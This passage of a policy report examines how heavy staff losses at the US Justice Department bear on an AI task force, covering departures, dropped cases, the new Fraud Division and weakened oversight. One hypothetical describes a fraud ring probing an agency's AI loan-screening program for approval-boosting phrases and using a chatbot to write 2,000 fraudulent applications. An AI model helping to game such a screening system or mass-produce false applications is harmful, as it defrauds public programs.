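Justice Connection counts more than 16,000 departures under Blanche's leadership, including a quarter of the department's attorneys. Official personnel data support the figure for attorneys. According to Fields, in *By the Numbers*, the department had 12,955 attorneys at the end of 2024, and about 3,402 (26 percent) had left by January 2026.

Above the Law's *10000 federal lawyers are gone* (2026), relaying a New York Times analysis, gives a lower figure for the loss, 21 percent, or more than 2,600 lawyers. That figure is probably net of new hires. News4JAX's *How thousands of departures from the DOJ are reshaping justice* (2026) reports that the department hired roughly 800 attorneys over about the same period, and 3,402 minus 800 is close to 2,600.

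The total of 16,000 is harder to check and less relevant to AI cases. In January the same group estimated 6,400 departures from a department with about 108,000 employees, according to OPB's *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026). The rise is so steep that it probably reflects a wider count as well as further departures. Many of those who left would never have worked on a deepfake fraud case. The Bureau of Prisons alone lost 4,512 people in 2025, Fields found.

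The department answers that it still has more than 10,000 lawyers, which fits the official data. In January it also claimed to have hired "thousands" of career attorneys, but all federal agencies together had hired only about 3,200 lawyers since the start of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). A spokesperson told Rogin and Schmitz that the departures showed how efficient the department had become (*How Trump and Bondi transformed the DOJ to push his agenda*). The Washington Examiner's *Over 10,000 lawyers have left the federal government* (2026) reported that Trump objected to the idea that the exodus was "a bad thing".

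Inexperience may be a bigger problem than the number of staff. Of the attorneys who left in 2025, 738 held leadership roles. The department is filling some of the gaps with beginners. McSwane and Rebala (2026), in *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They're Federal Prosecutors*, identified more than 50 new federal prosecutors with under three years' experience, at least seven of whom had graduated from law school in May. That is a small share of several thousand prosecutors, though the reporters think the true number is higher.

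Some of the lost expertise has gone to Colorado, whose AI law the department challenged in April. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had hired 22 former federal lawyers in a year.

### Cybercrime, export controls and fraud

Blanche has changed or proposed changing units the task force needs. In March 2025 he proposed cutting staff in the offices that handle export controls and counterintelligence and moving some cyber resources to the National Security Division. It's unclear how much of this the department carried out. In April 2025 he disbanded the department's specialist cryptocurrency team, whose skills would be useful in a case like the $129 million deepfake fraud, where the money ended up in cryptocurrency. The Criminal Division's computer crime section still advises prosecutors on digital assets.

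The Civil Division would bring most civil suits over false claims about AI. It has lost over 40 percent of its attorneys since February 2025, according to Fields. One of its managers told an appeals court that she needed more time because the lead lawyer on a case had left, the replacement had gone on extended leave, and she had nine other urgent cases.

The FBI lost 1,139 special agents in 2025, with an average of nearly 22 years of service. At least one in five of its agents worked on immigration enforcement at some point that year, according to an American Civil Liberties Union report described in Axios' *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report says* (2026). Agents working on immigration raids aren't available to trace a voice-cloning gang's bank accounts, and the money may be gone by the time they return.

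The department also dropped an unusual number of cases. ProPublica counted more than 23,000 closed without charges in the first six months of Trump's term, including over 900 involving fraud against federal programs or in federal purchasing. Prosecutors turned down 59 percent more white-collar cases and 93 percent more national security cases than the average under the three previous new administrations, according to Reason's *Justice Department Drops 23,000 Cases To Make Room for Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026).

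The department attributed the jump to a clean-up of old records. That probably explains part of it, since prosecutors had ten days in February 2025 to review every case opened before October 2022. The department also said that it charged slightly more people with fraud in 2025 than in the last year of the Biden administration, and that the cases involved larger losses. So it can still prosecute fraud, but it is less certain that it has people to spare for new and technically difficult cases.

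An AI case can be very technical. Suppose a company hands over 40 gigabytes of logs from an agent that sent false invoices. Somebody has to work out which model version was running, whether a prompt or a software update changed its behavior, and whether the company deleted anything. A newly graduated prosecutor can't do that alone, and neither can most experienced ones. The FBI and the computer crime section have forensic examiners, and the department can pay outside experts. Officials have not said how many people who understand AI agents are available to the task force.

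### The new Fraud Division

The National Fraud Enforcement Division has its own lawyers, which the task force lacks. Justice Connection notes that Blanche moved fraud attorneys to the division from the Criminal Division in April, despite earlier assurances that they would not be moved. In under six months, the division was "rapidly reshaping" the department and prompting more companies to investigate themselves, according to Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud*.

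The two groups will overlap wherever someone uses AI to take government money. For example, a federal agency might buy an AI program to screen applications for business loans. A ring abroad could then discover which phrases make the program more likely to approve an application, and use a chatbot to write 2,000 applications full of them. The Fraud Division would pursue the ring. The computer crime section would want the vendor's help, because the vendor's product was attacked. But if the vendor had promised the agency that its program caught 95 percent of false applications, the Civil Division would suspect the vendor of fraud too.

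The vendor now gets a request for cooperation from one office and a subpoena from another, both for the same logs. If its lawyers cooperate fully with the first office, they may help the second build a case against the vendor. According to Law360, Gibson Dunn's lawyers warned about this sort of parallel investigation, though they thought the department's final rule on the division had answered many other questions.

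Under an existing policy, department lawyers are supposed to coordinate so that a company doesn't pay several penalties for the same misconduct, but this helps mainly at the end of a case. The task force could help earlier by getting the offices to agree on whether the vendor is a witness or a suspect. If they refuse, the Fraud Division would probably prevail unless Blanche intervened, because it has the staff and the backing of Vice President Vance.

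### Who can check the department?

Judges are the strongest check once prosecutors have filed charges. They can dismiss a vindictive case, as the one against Abrego Garcia shows, and can sometimes limit what the government gains from a bargain with a defendant. In 2025 the department asked to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, while keeping the right to bring them back, arguing that the case was hindering his help with immigration enforcement. The judge dismissed the charges permanently so that the government couldn't use the threat of refiling them to pressure him. A judge could do the same if the department asked to drop charges against an AI company in return for its cooperation with the White House.

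But judges can't order prosecutors to bring a case. They also have little say over deferred prosecution agreements, which end many cases against large companies. In 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a judge may not reject such an agreement for being too lenient.

Grand juries can refuse to indict, which protects people the government wants to charge. In December 2025, two grand juries in Virginia declined to charge New York's attorney general, Letitia James, a prominent opponent of Trump. But a grand jury won't normally hear about a company that prosecutors have decided to leave alone.

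The department's internal watchdogs could examine such a decision, but they have shrunk. Complaints about how the department's lawyers handle cases normally go to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which has lost nearly half its staff during Trump's second term. The office is opening fewer investigations than at any time in 20 years, even though complaints have risen sharply, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

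The inspector general's office, which investigates waste and other misconduct, has lost about 17 percent of its staff. A deputy was performing the inspector general's duties in the spring, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. The administration's 2027 budget request for the Department of Justice would cut the office's funding by 28 percent, to $107.5 million. In January the office left political independence out of its annual list of the department's main challenges, after warning about it in each of the previous four years, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Watchdog Shuns Reference to Politicization in Assessment* (2026).

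Congress will probably become more active in January, when Democrats take control after the November elections. Begeek's *Aux États-Unis, le vocabulaire de l'IA devient une affaire politique* (2026), a French commentary, pointed out that technology companies still need the administration for large contracts, while the new majorities could investigate the companies' ties to the administration. A committee could call Woodward and Weiss to testify about their contacts with the White House, or subpoena an AI company's emails with officials.

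The department usually refuses to hand over files from open investigations. If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the US attorney in Washington, who works for Blanche, decides whether to prosecute. Congress has more control over money. It could restore the inspector general's budget or provide money that the department could spend only on AI specialists, though Trump could veto either bill.
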